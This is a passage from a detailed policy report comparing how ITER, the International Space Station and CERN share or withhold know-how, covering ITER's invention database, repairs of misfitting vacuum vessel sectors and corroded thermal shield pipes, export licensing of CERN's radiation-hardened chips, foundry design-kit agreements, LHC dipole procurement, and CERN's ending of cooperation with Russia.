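Members record declarations, inventions and licences in a central database. ITER Organization's *ITER Members share inventions and solutions* describes a clamping tool that a Korean engineer invented while working on power converters. The tool let one person do an assembly job that had taken three. Korea patented it and recorded it in the database, so other members could obtain a licence.

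The database held only 33 records at the time, few for a project with dozens of Procurement Arrangements. The work may have produced few inventions, since much of it used established methods. Suppliers may also have failed to report some. The Korean agency trained its suppliers because the rules could be "very unfamiliar" to them, which suggests that under-reporting was a real risk. In *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, Takano (2016) expected the number of records to grow and noted that specialists from all the agencies had met every year since 2009 to discuss such matters.

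### Spreading fusion industry to every member

ITER's members also wanted their own industries to learn how to build fusion reactors, an aim that conflicts with keeping know-how at home. In the agreement's preamble, they promise to share the scientific and technological benefits equally for fusion research, and other benefits equitably. A project concerned only with cost and secrecy might have bought all its strand from one or two experienced makers.

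ITER's members created new makers of niobium-tin strand. Before ITER, the world produced at most 15 tonnes of the strand a year, according to the ITER Organization's *Team work celebrated at last Conductor Meeting*. At the peak of ITER's production, the eight makers produced 15 tonnes a month. China, Korea and Russia each set up a company to meet their ITER obligations, and the ITER Organization judged all three ready to enter the commercial market. Vostner and colleagues found that the new companies performed as well as the better established makers.

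Members also duplicated expensive equipment. A factory needs a line 800 to 1,000 metres long to push cable into its steel tube. China, Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States each set one up, and all but the European one served only ITER. Vostner and colleagues say that national considerations as well as price influenced the purchases. They could not compare costs fully, because members supplied the strand in kind and disclosed little about the commercial terms.

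Companies in all six countries learned by making the strand themselves, so established makers did not have to share their files. However, the ITER Organization, the Domestic Agencies and their suppliers had met twice a year since 2008 to discuss production and learn from each other's experience. Those meetings, the governments' earlier research and ITER's testing may each have helped the new companies succeed, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

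The manufacturing skills a member's industry gains from in-kind procurement depend on which tasks the member receives. India supplies no part of the magnets, so its industry got no practice in making ITER's strand or coils. India has the same right as other members to use inventions made on the project, but to benefit from older secrets it would have to buy products made with them or negotiate a licence.

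### Private companies' access to ITER documents

ITER wrote its rules mainly for governments, public laboratories and suppliers. Private companies have since begun to design their own fusion reactors, and some want to learn from ITER's experience. In November 2024 the ITER Organization started a programme to help them, described in its *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*.

Companies based in a member country can request technical documents from ITER's internal archive. Staff screen each request for export controls and intellectual property, and the company signs a user agreement. By April 2026 ITER had shared more than 10,000 documents this way. ITER gives no figure for refusals, so the total does not show how much valuable material the screening holds back.

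American companies can also request information that originated in the US part of the project from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). Under ORNL's *Accessing ITER Information*, the laboratory can share documents only with US entities. It does not release material containing proprietary information that a supplier declared as background property, and refers such requests to the owner. A declaration made before a contract award can therefore limit what a start-up may read years later. If a document is under export control, a company officer must also sign a transfer agreement.

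A fusion start-up can thus expect to learn a lot about why ITER chose a design and what went wrong during construction, but much less about its suppliers' manufacturing methods. ITER is also publishing a handbook of its design principles and lessons, with all chapters due by the end of 2026. In late 2025 it released two software packages as open source, for modelling plasmas and simulating their control, after everyone who owned background intellectual property in them had agreed.

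ITER has also opened some expert meetings to private companies. Staff from Commonwealth Fusion Systems in the United States and ENN in China have completed the formalities to attend the topical groups in which members' scientists coordinate fusion research.

The scheme's value is still uncertain. ITER expected about 30 companies building fusion devices at its first workshop for private firms in May 2024, but Science|Business, a research policy news service, reported that some in the industry doubted there was much to learn. It also reported that companies based wholly in the United Kingdom would not receive all of ITER's knowledge. Under Article 4.3 of the annex, the Council must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing companies from non-member countries, so any of the seven members can block them.

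## Fitting and repairing parts whose makers keep their methods

Buying finished parts lets each member keep most of its manufacturing know-how at home, but somebody else then has to join the parts and repair them when they fail. Engineers at ITER, on the space station and at CERN have all had to investigate serious faults in parts that a partner supplied, which sometimes required knowing how the maker had built them.

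### ITER's vacuum vessel

ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma, is as tall as a six-storey building. Korea supplies four of its nine sectors and Europe five. ITER joins them at Cadarache with automated welding tools, which need the edges of neighbouring sectors to match closely. The first three sectors to arrive, all Korean, had edges outside the specified limits. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, by ITER engineers Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, explains that the welding machine could not have followed such uneven edges and that some tools would have collided with the sector.

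The cause was the order of the manufacturing steps. According to slides that Noh (2025) presented with the paper, the manufacturers machined the edges on each sector's four segments before welding the segments together, and did not allow for weld shrinkage. The engineers concluded that manufacturers should machine the edges last.

The French nuclear safety regulator, ASN (2022), inspected ITER on 1 February 2022 and found that the first misfits had come to light in May 2020. ITER had begun analysing the causes late and had not yet approved any measures to prevent the same fault in sectors still in production. ASN wrote that the Korean and European agencies should both have been able to learn from this experience as early as possible. It judged that ITER's handling of these and other faults showed a poor safety culture.

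A week earlier ASN had refused to let ITER begin assembling the reactor, which ITER had hoped to do from 1 February. The misfits were one of seven reasons. The others included radiation exposure, unfinished shielding and the weight the building would have to carry, so ASN would probably have refused even if the sectors had fitted. It asked for a thorough design review and a new safety file, and urged ITER to avoid any work on the affected sectors that would be hard to undo. In *The next step in ITER licensing* (2022), Gilles Perrier, ITER's head of safety and quality, said more mildly that the regulator wanted "some further clarifications".

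In May 2022 ITER lowered its first module, a vessel sector with two magnet coils and a thermal shield, into the assembly pit. It planned to repair the module's edges in place but had to lift the module out again in 2023.

None of these accounts blames secrecy for the misfit. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* calls distortion from welding a common industrial difficulty, and ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* reports that all nine sectors have the fault to some degree because the Korean and European manufacturers used the same welding techniques. The delay in passing on the lesson is harder to explain. ASN attributed the delay to ITER's late analysis and asked how ITER would share such information in future. It did not report that either agency had withheld anything, but it did not rule out that confidentiality had slowed the exchange.

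The repairers didn't need the manufacturers' methods. They scanned the edges to within a tenth of a millimetre, welded on metal where there was too little, and cut the edges back to shape with portable milling machines. About 24 kilograms of metal would have filled the hollows on the first sector, but ITER planned to add about 75 kilograms and machine most of it away, because machining is simpler and does not alter the properties of the steel. According to ITER's *Component repair*, the contract for two of the Korean sectors went to the Italian companies SIMIC and Ansaldo.

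The regulator can ask for more than a customer can. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, planned to check the repair procedures for ITER's vacuum vessel and the tests that qualified them, because the vessel has to contain radioactive substances. In April 2026 its successor, ASNR, agreed to exempt the vessel from the fission-based rules for pressure equipment (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026).

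### Corroded pipes in the thermal shield

The second defect at ITER was in the thermal shield, a set of silver-plated steel panels placed between the vessel and the superconducting magnets to keep heat from the magnets. Cold helium flows through more than 20 kilometres of pipe welded to the panels. Korea's agency designed the shield with Korean industry from 2007, according to the conference abstract *Design Finalization and R&D Activities before the Start of Manufacture* (2014). ITER names the Korean company SFA as the manufacturer of the vessel shield panels for all nine sectors.

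In July 2020 a routine test found a pinhole leak, which ITER put down to a welding fault. Further tests in late 2021 found three much smaller leaks, each so small that the escaping gas would take about 30 years to fill a party balloon. ITER feared they came from stress corrosion cracking, in which a chemical attacks metal already under strain. That would have put the whole system at risk.

ITER's *Finding infinitesimal needles in a haystack* describes how CERN's materials laboratory examined pieces of pipe that ITER had cut out. The laboratory found the cracks by X-ray scanning, then sliced and polished the metal around them. By September 2022 the investigators had found the same cracking in other pipes that were not yet leaking. Such cracks can grow by 0.1 to 10 millimetres a year, and the pipe walls were about 2 millimetres thick. Nobody can reach the vessel's shield once it is sealed between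 the vessel and the magnets, so ITER decided to replace all the pipes on the shield rather than wait for leaks.

The chemical was chlorine, left over from the hydrochloric acid the manufacturer had used to clean the panels before coating them with nickel and silver. Traces remained in tiny pockets beside the pipe welds. ITER thought the main fault was the way the pipes were attached, which made it impossible to wash out all the residue.

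Secrecy probably explains little of this. ITER would have seen the design of a pipe joint on drawings in its reviews, and the coating process was not entirely confidential. Staff of the Korean agency, SFA and the coating company COTEC had published tests of their silver bath in *Development of silver coating process and facilities for ITER thermal shield* (2016). It is unclear from the sources whether ITER's reviewers knew about the acid before the leaks appeared. An expert who knew about both the acid and the joint might have asked where the acid would drain.

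Checks on the finished panels were a poor way to find this fault, because a leak test detects a crack only after it has gone through the pipe wall. ITER also could not compare SFA with a second manufacturer, as it could compare its eight makers of superconducting strand with one another.

ITER gave the repair work to INOX India and ordered two new sets of panels from another Korean company, SamHong, in case the repair failed. The repairers removed the pipes, machined 2 millimetres off the steel around them and attached pipes made of a more resistant steel. They polished the panels instead of recoating them with silver, since polished steel reflects heat almost as well. They also found that the silver on some panels was only a few micrometres thick, although the specification required more than five. Those panels had corroded in the damp air of a port after a customs inspection. Inspectors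 could have measured the coating without knowing how SFA applied it, so weak checking is a likelier explanation for the thin coating than secrecy.

The defects led ITER to publish parts of its suppliers' processes. In November 2022 it identified the acid, the nickel layer and the place where the residue collected, but gave no recipe for the coating bath. Pietro Barabaschi, the Director-General, said that ITER had a duty to warn other scientists who were dealing with similar assemblies. ITER's licence also covers the makers' confidential methods where it needs them for repairs, but the published accounts do not mention ITER using the licence to obtain them.

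### The delay and the cost

Noh and colleagues expected that taking the first module apart would cause a delay of about three years. ITER resumed assembling modules in September 2024 and moved the first two repaired modules into the pit in April and June 2025. By mid-2025 it had repaired four vessel sectors and five thermal shields.

The delay cannot be divided between the two defects, because ITER removed the module to deal with both. ITER had hoped to repair the vessel edges in the pit, but a closer study showed that tools would not fit and that the pit would be hard to keep clean. The defect in the shield was then the deciding reason to remove the module.

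The schedule ITER approved in 2016 set first plasma for December 2025 and operation with deuterium and tritium for 2035. It was already in trouble because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). In late 2022 ITER could not yet estimate the cost of the repairs, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER to replace 23km of cooling pipes on thermal shield panels*, and the engineers' 2025 paper gives no figure.

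### The air leak in Zvezda

Russia supplied the space station's Zvezda module and is responsible for repairing it. A short tunnel connects the module to a docking port, and since 2019 cracks in the tunnel have let small amounts of air escape. Roscosmos has applied temporary and permanent sealants. The crew keep the hatch to the tunnel closed unless they need to go through it.

The leak grew in February 2024 and in April reached its highest rate up to that point. In June NASA gave it the highest possible rating in its risk system, five out of five for both likelihood and severity. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported in September that the cracks and leaks were a top safety risk to the station. SpaceNews reported that NASA then played down the concern because the agency had recently reduced the leak.

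NASA and Roscosmos could not agree on the cause of the leak. Bob Cabana, the former astronaut who led NASA's advisory committee on the station, described both positions in November 2024, as Space.com reported in *The ISS has been leaking for 5 years*. The Russian engineers thought tiny vibrations had repeatedly flexed the metal until it cracked. NASA thought several causes had probably combined, including mechanical stress and the properties of the material. The agencies also disagreed about the danger. NASA feared a "catastrophic failure" of part of the module, according to AIAA's *NASA and Roscosmos Unable to Agree on Cause and Severity* (2024).

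The sources do not show how much, if anything, secrecy contributed to the disagreement over the cracks. The partners' duty to exchange data is strongest for interfaces and safety, and it may not cover records of how a factory rolled and welded a hull in the last century. If NASA lacked those records, it would have had trouble testing its own explanation. But none of these reports mentions a request that Russia refused, and two teams with identical data can disagree about why old metal cracks. The part is also in orbit, where nobody can cut out a piece and send it to a neutral laboratory as ITER did.

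In the first week of June 2026, Roscosmos noticed that the leak had increased again while the crew were handling cargo from a Progress supply ship. The crew took shelter, according to Scientific American. Roscosmos said they were not in danger and the station's air supplies could easily make up the loss. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who follows spaceflight, told the magazine that a small crack could suddenly become much larger, though he thought this unlikely. NASA (2026) said the two agencies had worked together to find the root cause. Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026) reported that they still had no permanent fix seven years after the cracks appeared.

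### Magnet supports at CERN

The failure at CERN was much quicker to resolve. A row of three magnets called an inner triplet squeezes the beams on either side of each of the four points where the Large Hadron Collider's beams cross. Laboratories and companies in the United States, Japan and Europe designed and built the triplets. Fermilab, an American national laboratory near Chicago, assembled the magnets, and Berkeley Lab supplied the boxes that feed them power and liquid helium.

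On 27 March 2007 CERN was testing a triplet of magnets in the tunnel by raising the pressure inside it towards 25 bar, a quarter above its maximum design pressure. At 19 bar the supports inside the first magnet broke. Feher, Darve and colleagues, engineers from the laboratories involved, explain that one end of the magnet's helium vessel was rigid and the other had large flexible bellows, so the pressure on the two ends did not balance and pushed the magnet lengthwise. Its supports, made of glass cloth and epoxy, were too weak to resist.

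An earlier failure had hidden the flaw. In November 2006, a copper heat exchanger in another triplet collapsed at about 12 bar, ending the test before the pressure was high enough to break the supports. Engineers later inspected that triplet and found that its supports had also begun to fail.

Fermilab and CERN calculated the forces separately, and by 28 March, one day after the accident, both had found that the supports were inadequate. Within a week, Fermilab (2007) announced that its designers had not included the lengthwise force and that four design reviews had missed the omission. CERN took charge of the repair, with Fermilab staff on site. On 24 and 25 April, experts from CERN, a French national laboratory and Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States reviewed the proposed solution and looked for other hidden defects in the triplets.

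The repair had to work inside the tunnel. The engineers attached four metal cartridges to each of the two outer magnets in a triplet. The cartridges combine two metals that shrink by different amounts, so they hold the magnet firmly while letting it contract as it cools. The first parts arrived in late May, the first repaired triplet passed its test in early July, and the team had modified all the triplets by the end of August. Only the damaged triplet and one feed box had to leave the tunnel, according to CERN's *Triplets pass their pressure test* (2007). The last pressure test was in March 2008, in line with CERN's wider plan for starting up the machine.

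Secrecy does not appear to have contributed to this failure. CERN had enough of the design to check it independently, and the makers were public laboratories that published their mistake. Dividing the work is more likely to have contributed, because the force depended on how one magnet connected to the next, and such details are easy to overlook when several teams share a design. The laboratories' engineers did not cite this as a cause, and Fermilab called the failure an engineering oversight. However, TapRooT's *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned*, a page by the company whose method the analysts used, reports that an outside analysis for Fermilab's operator in September 2007 examined the agreements and specifications between the parties as well as the design.

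### Reviews of in-kind procurement at ITER

ITER's management had drawn criticism long before the repairs. *Bold Ambition*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' review of large international science projects, summarises a 2013 assessment, one of those ITER must commission every two years. The assessment found that the central organisation could not manage the members' Domestic Agencies. Each agency had its own budget and staff, and its political interests could conflict with the project's. The Academy also blamed governments for putting diplomacy ahead of science when they set ITER up.

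In-kind procurement makes this problem worse because the agencies hold the contracts and the money. If a Korean factory and a European factory make the same mistake, the Director-General has to work through two agencies to correct it. The Academy did not name secrecy as a cause, and neither did the assessment, as the Academy describes it.

The arrangement also makes the project's cost hard to determine. The Academy cites estimates of about $22 billion from the ITER Organization and up to $65 billion from the US Department of Energy. Members pay for their parts at home and need not publish what they spent, so outsiders cannot easily check either estimate.

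After the assessment, ITER appointed a new Director-General, Bernard Bigot, who promised a more realistic schedule and less political influence. The Academy credited his reforms with restoring European support and American cash contributions, but it wrote before ITER disclosed the defects in the vessel and the shield. ASN's 2022 inspection suggests that the reforms had not solved the problem of passing lessons between agencies' factories in time.

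Governments defend in-kind contributions because they say these bring in money and develop industry. OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), based on surveys of funders and facility managers, reports that many funders are close to the limit of what they can pay. It recommends more flexible in-kind contributions so that more countries can take part, and advises partners to state at the start what industrial return they expect. ITER supports the claim about industry, since China, Korea and Russia all gained new companies able to make superconducting strand.

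The claim about funding is weaker. Congress votes on American contributions each year, and the Academy warns that a full member that helps run a project, as the United States does at ITER, may fail to meet its commitments. It suggests a limited, well-defined contribution instead, citing American support for CERN as the example. A country that chooses this has less influence over the project, but the host laboratory can take charge when a part fails, as CERN did with the triplets.

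## Open publication and controlled parts at CERN

CERN took charge of the failed magnet supports in 2007 because it had enough of the design information to check them. It can hold and share designs more freely than ITER or the space station can, partly because its founders chose a subject with few secrets. The CERN Convention's duty to publish and ban on military work apply to everything CERN does. But its detectors contain electronics on export control lists, and it depends on chip makers that keep their methods confidential.

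### Why CERN can publish its results

A typical result in particle physics is the mass of a particle or how often it decays in a particular way. Nobody has found a way to build a weapon or a product from such a number, so a government gains little by keeping it from rivals. Publishing it helps physicists a lot, because other groups can then check the analysis.

Publication also frees the physicists from most export rules, because American and European law exempt published information and basic research. The EU also exempts the minimum information needed for a patent application. In its *Checklist for export control* (2024), the Swedish university KTH asks staff to state which of these exemptions applies.

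The exemptions do not cover equipment or information that someone else supplied in confidence. To stay within the American exemption, Berkeley Lab tells its staff to contact a specialist instead of signing confidentiality agreements themselves. But chip designers for CERN's detectors cannot avoid such agreements.

### Radiation-hardened chips

The collider's experiments contain more than a million custom chips, according to *Microelectronics at CERN* (Moreira, 2023). Many sit close to the collisions, where radiation gradually degrades them. After the planned upgrade, a typical chip in the ATLAS detector will have to withstand 100 million rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), and chips in the innermost layers will have to withstand a billion.

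The export control entry for these chips starts at 500,000 rad. A typical chip for the upgraded detector must withstand 200 times that dose, and one for the innermost layers 2,000 times. Governments control such chips because military satellites and nuclear missiles need them. The entry depends on what a chip is designed or rated to withstand, so it covers CERN's chips even though their purpose is peaceful.

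CERN's designers once relied on special manufacturing processes for radiation-hardened chips. They now use ordinary commercial processes, because radiation does much less harm to the thin insulating layer in modern transistors. They also take precautions, such as making transistors larger than the minimum size or building three copies of a circuit so that two can correct an error in the third.

CERN tests each commercial process because chips from some factories withstand radiation better than others. At 200 million rad, the worst-affected test circuit slowed by about 23% in one process with 65-nanometre features and by about 5% in a newer 28-nanometre process. CERN's researchers have published these figures, although satellite designers could use them too, and Moreira presented them in Nanjing at a workshop on China's proposed collider. However, CERN needs a licence to ship the chips it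 makes with these processes.

The controls can also cover equipment that contains radiation-hardened chips. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security amended its rules to clarify when they cover computers and telecommunications equipment with such chips, in *Clarification of Controls on Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits*.

### Swiss licences for shipping chips

Permanent exports of controlled goods from CERN, and temporary ones to countries outside the EU, leave from the Swiss side of the site and need authorisation from SECO, the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs. CERN's *Meyrin_exp_US*, a page of shipping instructions current as of October 2024, explains the procedure. For a chip, the sender enters its control-list number and declares that nobody will use it for missiles. If the item also needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, CERN allows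 only a temporary shipment. The remaining steps depend on the destination.

SECO has given CERN a general licence to send any dual-use goods, on loan or permanently, to 29 countries. They include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and much of the EU, but not China, India, Pakistan, Russia or Iran. The list also leaves out Israel and Romania, which are full members of CERN, and includes Argentina, which is not a member. It follows Swiss export policy, so joining CERN does not make it easier for a country to receive controlled goods.

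A second licence covered only radiation-hardened custom chips that the recipient would send back. SECO's *Licence générale extraordinaire d'exportation LGE No. 8042828* (2023) allowed such loans anywhere in the world, with exceptions:

- Loans to Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova needed individual licences. SECO gave no reason, but it may have feared that goods would travel on to Russia.
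- Loans to military recipients or arms companies also needed individual licences.
- The licence did not cover activities subject to Swiss sanctions. CERN's instructions were stricter and told staff not to use it for any country under sanctions.

Other exports need an individual licence, for which the recipient must provide an end-user certificate. The rules therefore treated the five countries' institutes differently:

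| Destination | Radiation-hardened chips on loan | Permanent export of controlled goods |
|---|---|---|
| The 29 listed countries | General licence | General licence |
| China, India and Pakistan | Worldwide loan licence | Individual licence |
| Russia and Iran | Loan licence not available, because of Swiss sanctions | Individual licence, if sanctions allow the export |

A Chinese institute could receive CERN's chips, mount them on detector modules and return the modules to Geneva without a new licence. If the institute wanted to keep a few chips for its own tests, CERN had to apply for one. The same rules applied to institutes in Pakistan and India, although both countries are associate members of CERN. These instructions date from a month before CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ended.

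The loan licence ran until 7 March 2025, and SECO may have changed the terms or the list of countries since then. Anyone exporting listed goods still needs a SECO licence, according to BAZG's *Dual-use goods* (2026), guidance from the Swiss customs office that counts technology and software as goods.

#### A delayed shipment to Mexico

The system works only if the sender recognises a controlled item. On CERN's *Attestation Classification* (2018), a member of staff certifies that goods needing no licence have been compared with the Swiss lists. A physicist who overlooks a controlled chip on a circuit board could sign the form in good faith, much as NASA accepted a supplier's mistaken classification in 1997.

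In late October 2024, physicists had a box of parts ready to ship to Mexico, where an institute was to build particle detectors. According to *New Document EDH/SHIP2 for the shipment to Mexico* (2024), a chain of CERN e-mails, colleagues then realised that new electronic boards in the box fell under export controls. They prepared a new request under the loan licence, and the shipping office approved it on 5 November. The next day the office noticed that the loan licence did not apply because the boards would stay in Mexico. It had to request an individual licence, and asked for an end-user form, a technical description and proof that the boards were a donation.

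CERN approved the paperwork before it noticed the mistake, but caught it before the box left. The parts were a gift between two groups of physicists, and Mexico was under no particular suspicion. An institute in a country that worries Swiss officials more could expect a longer wait.

### Design files from commercial chip makers

To design a chip, engineers need a set of files called a design kit from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. The kit describes what the factory can make and how its transistors behave. Foundries guard their kits because competitors could use them to learn about the manufacturing process.

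A foundry's standard confidentiality agreement forbids a customer from sharing this information with anyone else. That suits a company designing its own chip, but 24 institutes worked together on the pixel chips for upgrades to two CERN experiments. Under the standard terms, an engineer at one institute could not send a half-finished circuit to a colleague at another.

CERN first negotiated special terms in 1997, with IBM, according to *ASIC Support & Foundry Services* (Caratelli, Kloukinas and Andorno, 2023). For the 28-nanometre process, CERN drew up a three-way agreement for particle physics with the foundry and IMEC, a Belgian microelectronics research centre that acts as the broker. An institute that signs it can exchange designs with the other signatories. Every engineer who wants access must also sign an individual agreement. By October 2023, 42 institutes had signed, and the group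 had produced 14 prototype chips in 2022–23.

Signatories also get radiation measurements, training and a library of tested circuit blocks contributed by other institutes, though each block still belongs to its designer. CERN has kept the confidential part as small as it can. According to CERN's *TSMC 65nm*, the core of its design scripts is open to everyone, and only the files with information specific to the foundry's process require the agreement.

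The foundries also restrict what physicists may do with their own improvements. Kloukinas (2013), in *Microelectronics User Group Meeting*, describes the terms for a 65-nanometre process whose standard circuits performed poorly under radiation. The foundry let CERN modify these circuits, but CERN could share the modified versions only with signatories, had to give them back to the foundry and could not use them with another foundry.

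CERN acts as the hub, much as NASA does on the space station. DRD7, a collaboration that develops detector electronics, describes the arrangement in *Complex Imaging ASICs and Technologies* (2023). Institutes sign the confidentiality agreement and send their designs to CERN, which combines them and submits them to the foundry. By November 2025, according to DRD7, users needed signed compliance letters as well as the confidentiality agreement to receive CERN's additions to the design kit.

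#### Who is left out

Export restrictions apply to the design kits of both foundries CERN used in 2013, but Kloukinas did not name the countries affected. CERN lists the institutes that have signed the 28-nanometre agreement, but this list does not show which institutes a foundry refused or which never applied.

The clearest evidence on exclusion is EUROPRACTICE's *Company Questionnaire* (2022), a general customer form that CERN did not write. IMEC used it for customers of a European chip design service. It requires them to promise not to supply items or technical data to anyone "in or from" North Korea, Syria, Russia, Iran, Sudan or Crimea. "From" could cover an Iranian engineer at an Italian university. The form does not name China, India or Pakistan, but customers must also promise not to supply anyone on a list of restricted parties.

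If the foundries apply similar terms to CERN's partners, an Iranian physicist can analyse the collisions a chip recorded and co-author the resulting paper, but cannot open the chip's design files. CERN cannot waive these terms, because the foundry owns the files and several governments' export laws may apply to the files.

CERN also depends on the foundries' commercial decisions. In early 2026 the Taiwanese company TSMC stopped the shared prototype runs for its 130-nanometre process, which physicists use widely. OMEGA, a French group that designs chips for physics, reports in *TSMC 130 nm status* (2026) that TSMC also set a deadline for submitting new designs.

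### How CERN bought its dipole magnets

The chip makers keep their manufacturing process and let CERN's partners use it under restrictions, whereas CERN kept the process for making the Large Hadron Collider's main magnets and taught it to the manufacturers.

The collider's 1,232 dipole magnets, each about 15 metres long, bend the proton beams around the ring. Their fields must match to within about one part in 10,000. CERN at first planned to buy nearly finished products and let each supplier decide how to make them. It changed its mind after years of research and prototypes, according to *The longest journey* (Rossi, 2006), an account by a CERN physicist involved in the project. The final contracts specified both the design and the manufacturing process, with "only minor degrees of freedom left to the companies", mainly in winding and assembling the coils.

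#### Teaching three firms one method

CERN chose three suppliers: the French consortium Alstom–Jeumont, Ansaldo in Italy and Babcock Noell in Germany. Each made 30 magnets as a trial before a main order of 386. According to CERN's proposal to its Finance Committee, the French consortium's price for its main order was about €76 million, or roughly €197,000 to assemble each magnet.

The firms learned the method in person as well as from documents. CERN assembled about 25 magnets in its own workshop, and the companies sent staff to Geneva for training. CERN developed an automatic process for welding the magnets' 15-metre steel shells on one press, then bought three more presses, one for each supplier (CERN Courier, 2002).

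CERN's *Technical Specification for the Supply of 1158 Cold Masses* (2001) shows how much control CERN kept. A cold mass is the part of a magnet that liquid helium cools.

- CERN supplied 17 kinds of component, including the superconducting cable, the steel collars that hold the coils and the insulating tape.
- It lent the firms the large presses and much of the measuring equipment.
- It gave them its original computer drawings, and had to approve their manufacturing drawings before production could start.
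- Its staff had free access to the factories, including subcontractors' premises, and one inspector was based at each supplier.
- It took responsibility for the quality of the magnetic field if a firm followed the procedure correctly. The firms were responsible for assembly faults.

CERN hired and paid all three dipole manufacturers directly, so its engineers did not have to go through a national agency to reach the factories. ITER has much less access to its suppliers because the Domestic Agencies hold the contracts.

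#### What CERN gained and what it risked

CERN could use magnets from different factories interchangeably, which made installation easier. Buying components centrally also gave CERN larger orders and uniform materials, and let it order the cable before choosing who would assemble the magnets. The bidders cut their prices by more than 20%, partly because CERN accepted most of the risk.

Central control helped CERN find faults quickly. The firms measured the magnetic field of each assembled pair of coils, and CERN usually told them within two hours whether to go on. When a series of defective coils appeared during mass production, CERN traced them to procedures that left too little room for mistakes by newly hired staff. It also audited quality control at all three contractors, as Modena, Bajko and colleagues describe in *LHC Superconducting Dipole Production Follow-up*. Rossi attributes the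 low error rate that followed partly to these audits. At ITER, by contrast, the French regulator found that the lesson of the misfitting vessel sectors had not reached every factory in time.

This control gave CERN more work and risk. It moved 120,000 tonnes of material around Europe, and a late component could have left it paying for idle factories, which Rossi says almost happened a few times. The suppliers were on course to deliver the last magnets for the tunnel in October 2006, in line with the collider's schedule. Rossi had a stake in the project's reputation, but the delivery figures support his view that the approach worked.

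CERN held the know-how but did not keep it secret. The 2001 specification, available on a CERN website, gives details that many manufacturers would protect, such as the temperature for curing the insulation (190 °C), the tension for wrapping the tape and the force of the press. A reader would still lack the skills that the firms' staff learned in Geneva. CERN kept control through its drawings, its contracts and the measurements from all three factories.

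#### What the firms kept

The firms decided how to organise production. Babcock Noell studied the sequence of operations with the University of Hanover, found that winding the coils would be the bottleneck, and hired 30–40% more people than its competitors. It finished seven months early. Ansaldo did almost everything in Genoa, while the French consortium made its coils at one site and shipped them 500 kilometres to another.

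The firms also kept their experienced workers. Technicians who had trained for years on prototypes became supervisors in mass production, and the firms could use them on other contracts. In 1999 Noell and Ansaldo, both early dipole suppliers, jointly won a DM 110 million order for 50 superconducting coils for Wendelstein 7-X, a German fusion experiment, according to CERN Courier's *Superconducting dipole magnet consortium* (1999). Their prototype work may have helped them win it, but mass production for CERN cannot explain the order because it came before the main dipole contracts.

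The suppliers were all in member states, so CERN did not have to teach its method to a company in a rival country. ITER's members, several of which compete with one another, insisted on building up their own industries. If a central laboratory had taught all of them its best process, each government would have gained know-how that others might want to withhold.

### Whether openness depends on the subject

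Sceptics can argue that CERN is open only because its science has little military value. A rival state gains nothing from knowing the mass of a particle, so governments can allow open publication. CERN's own practice partly supports this argument, since chips that could be useful in a missile are shipped under licence and their design files are covered by confidentiality agreements.

Others see the openness as a deliberate choice, made when secrecy was the norm in nuclear physics. Seifert, in a blog essay on CERN's founding, gives much of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who led the effort to set it up. In 1942 Amaldi gave up fission research to avoid contributing to the war. In 1946 he turned down a professorship in Chicago because the secrecy surrounding Enrico Fermi's work there shocked him. He wanted a European laboratory without military involvement.

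Seifert also describes a more calculating motive. Isidor Rabi, an American physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, put forward the UNESCO resolution that led to CERN. In Seifert's account, Rabi saw a shared laboratory as a way to stabilise Europe in America's interest. Without reactors, it would occupy European physicists, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and produce science that Americans could use. Seifert calls the essay a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research, so its claims about motives are tentative.

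Amaldi and Rabi chose openness for CERN largely by choosing its subject, which excluded weapons and reactor research. That work continued in national programmes, where governments could keep it secret. If CERN had included reactors, its members would have had a strong reason to restrict what it published.

The choice of rules still matters once the subject is settled, because the American exclusion for fundamental research applies only to researchers who remain free to publish. CERN used this freedom even close to a controlled technology when it published the results of its radiation tests. It could have shared them only with its partners, as the foundries do with their design kits.

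## Russia's place in the three projects after 2022

CERN publishes its results, so it had few secrets to protect when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. European governments then cut official research ties with Russia, and CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024. Russia is still a full member of ITER, and its cosmonauts still share the space station with American astronauts.

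### How CERN ended its agreements

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member state, and had no vote on the Council. Its institutes took part under a 2019 cooperation agreement. According to CERN (2023), such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire. The Council could therefore end the relationship without Russia's consent and without breaking the agreement.

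On 8 March 2022 the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. It also suspended all exchanges of funds, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. CERN scientists stopped sitting on scientific committees at Russian institutions, and Russian scientists stopped sitting on CERN's. In June 2022 the Council decided to end its agreements with both countries when they expired, according to CERN's *Solidarity with Ukraine*.

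In December 2023, the CERN Council confirmed that it would end its cooperation agreements with Belarus and Russia when they expired. The agreement with Belarus expired on 27 June 2024, so CERN had to give notice by 27 December 2023. The agreement with Russia expired on 30 November 2024, two years and nine months after the invasion of Ukraine.

Hundreds of scientists from Russian institutes remained CERN users until then. In spring 2023, however, the experiments decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off the author lists of their papers, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

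### A rule based on the employer

CERN cut its ties with institutions in Russia and Belarus but kept working with Russian and Belarusian citizens affiliated with institutions elsewhere. A Russian physicist employed by a German university could therefore continue at CERN, but a German physicist affiliated only with a Moscow institute could not. Restrictions under US export law instead depend on a person's citizenship or permanent residence, as did NASA's 2025 restrictions on Chinese nationals.

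Estimates of how many people the decision affected vary:

- heise online's *CERN* (2024) gives more than 400 people from the two countries at the end, down from 1,000 at the start of the invasion.
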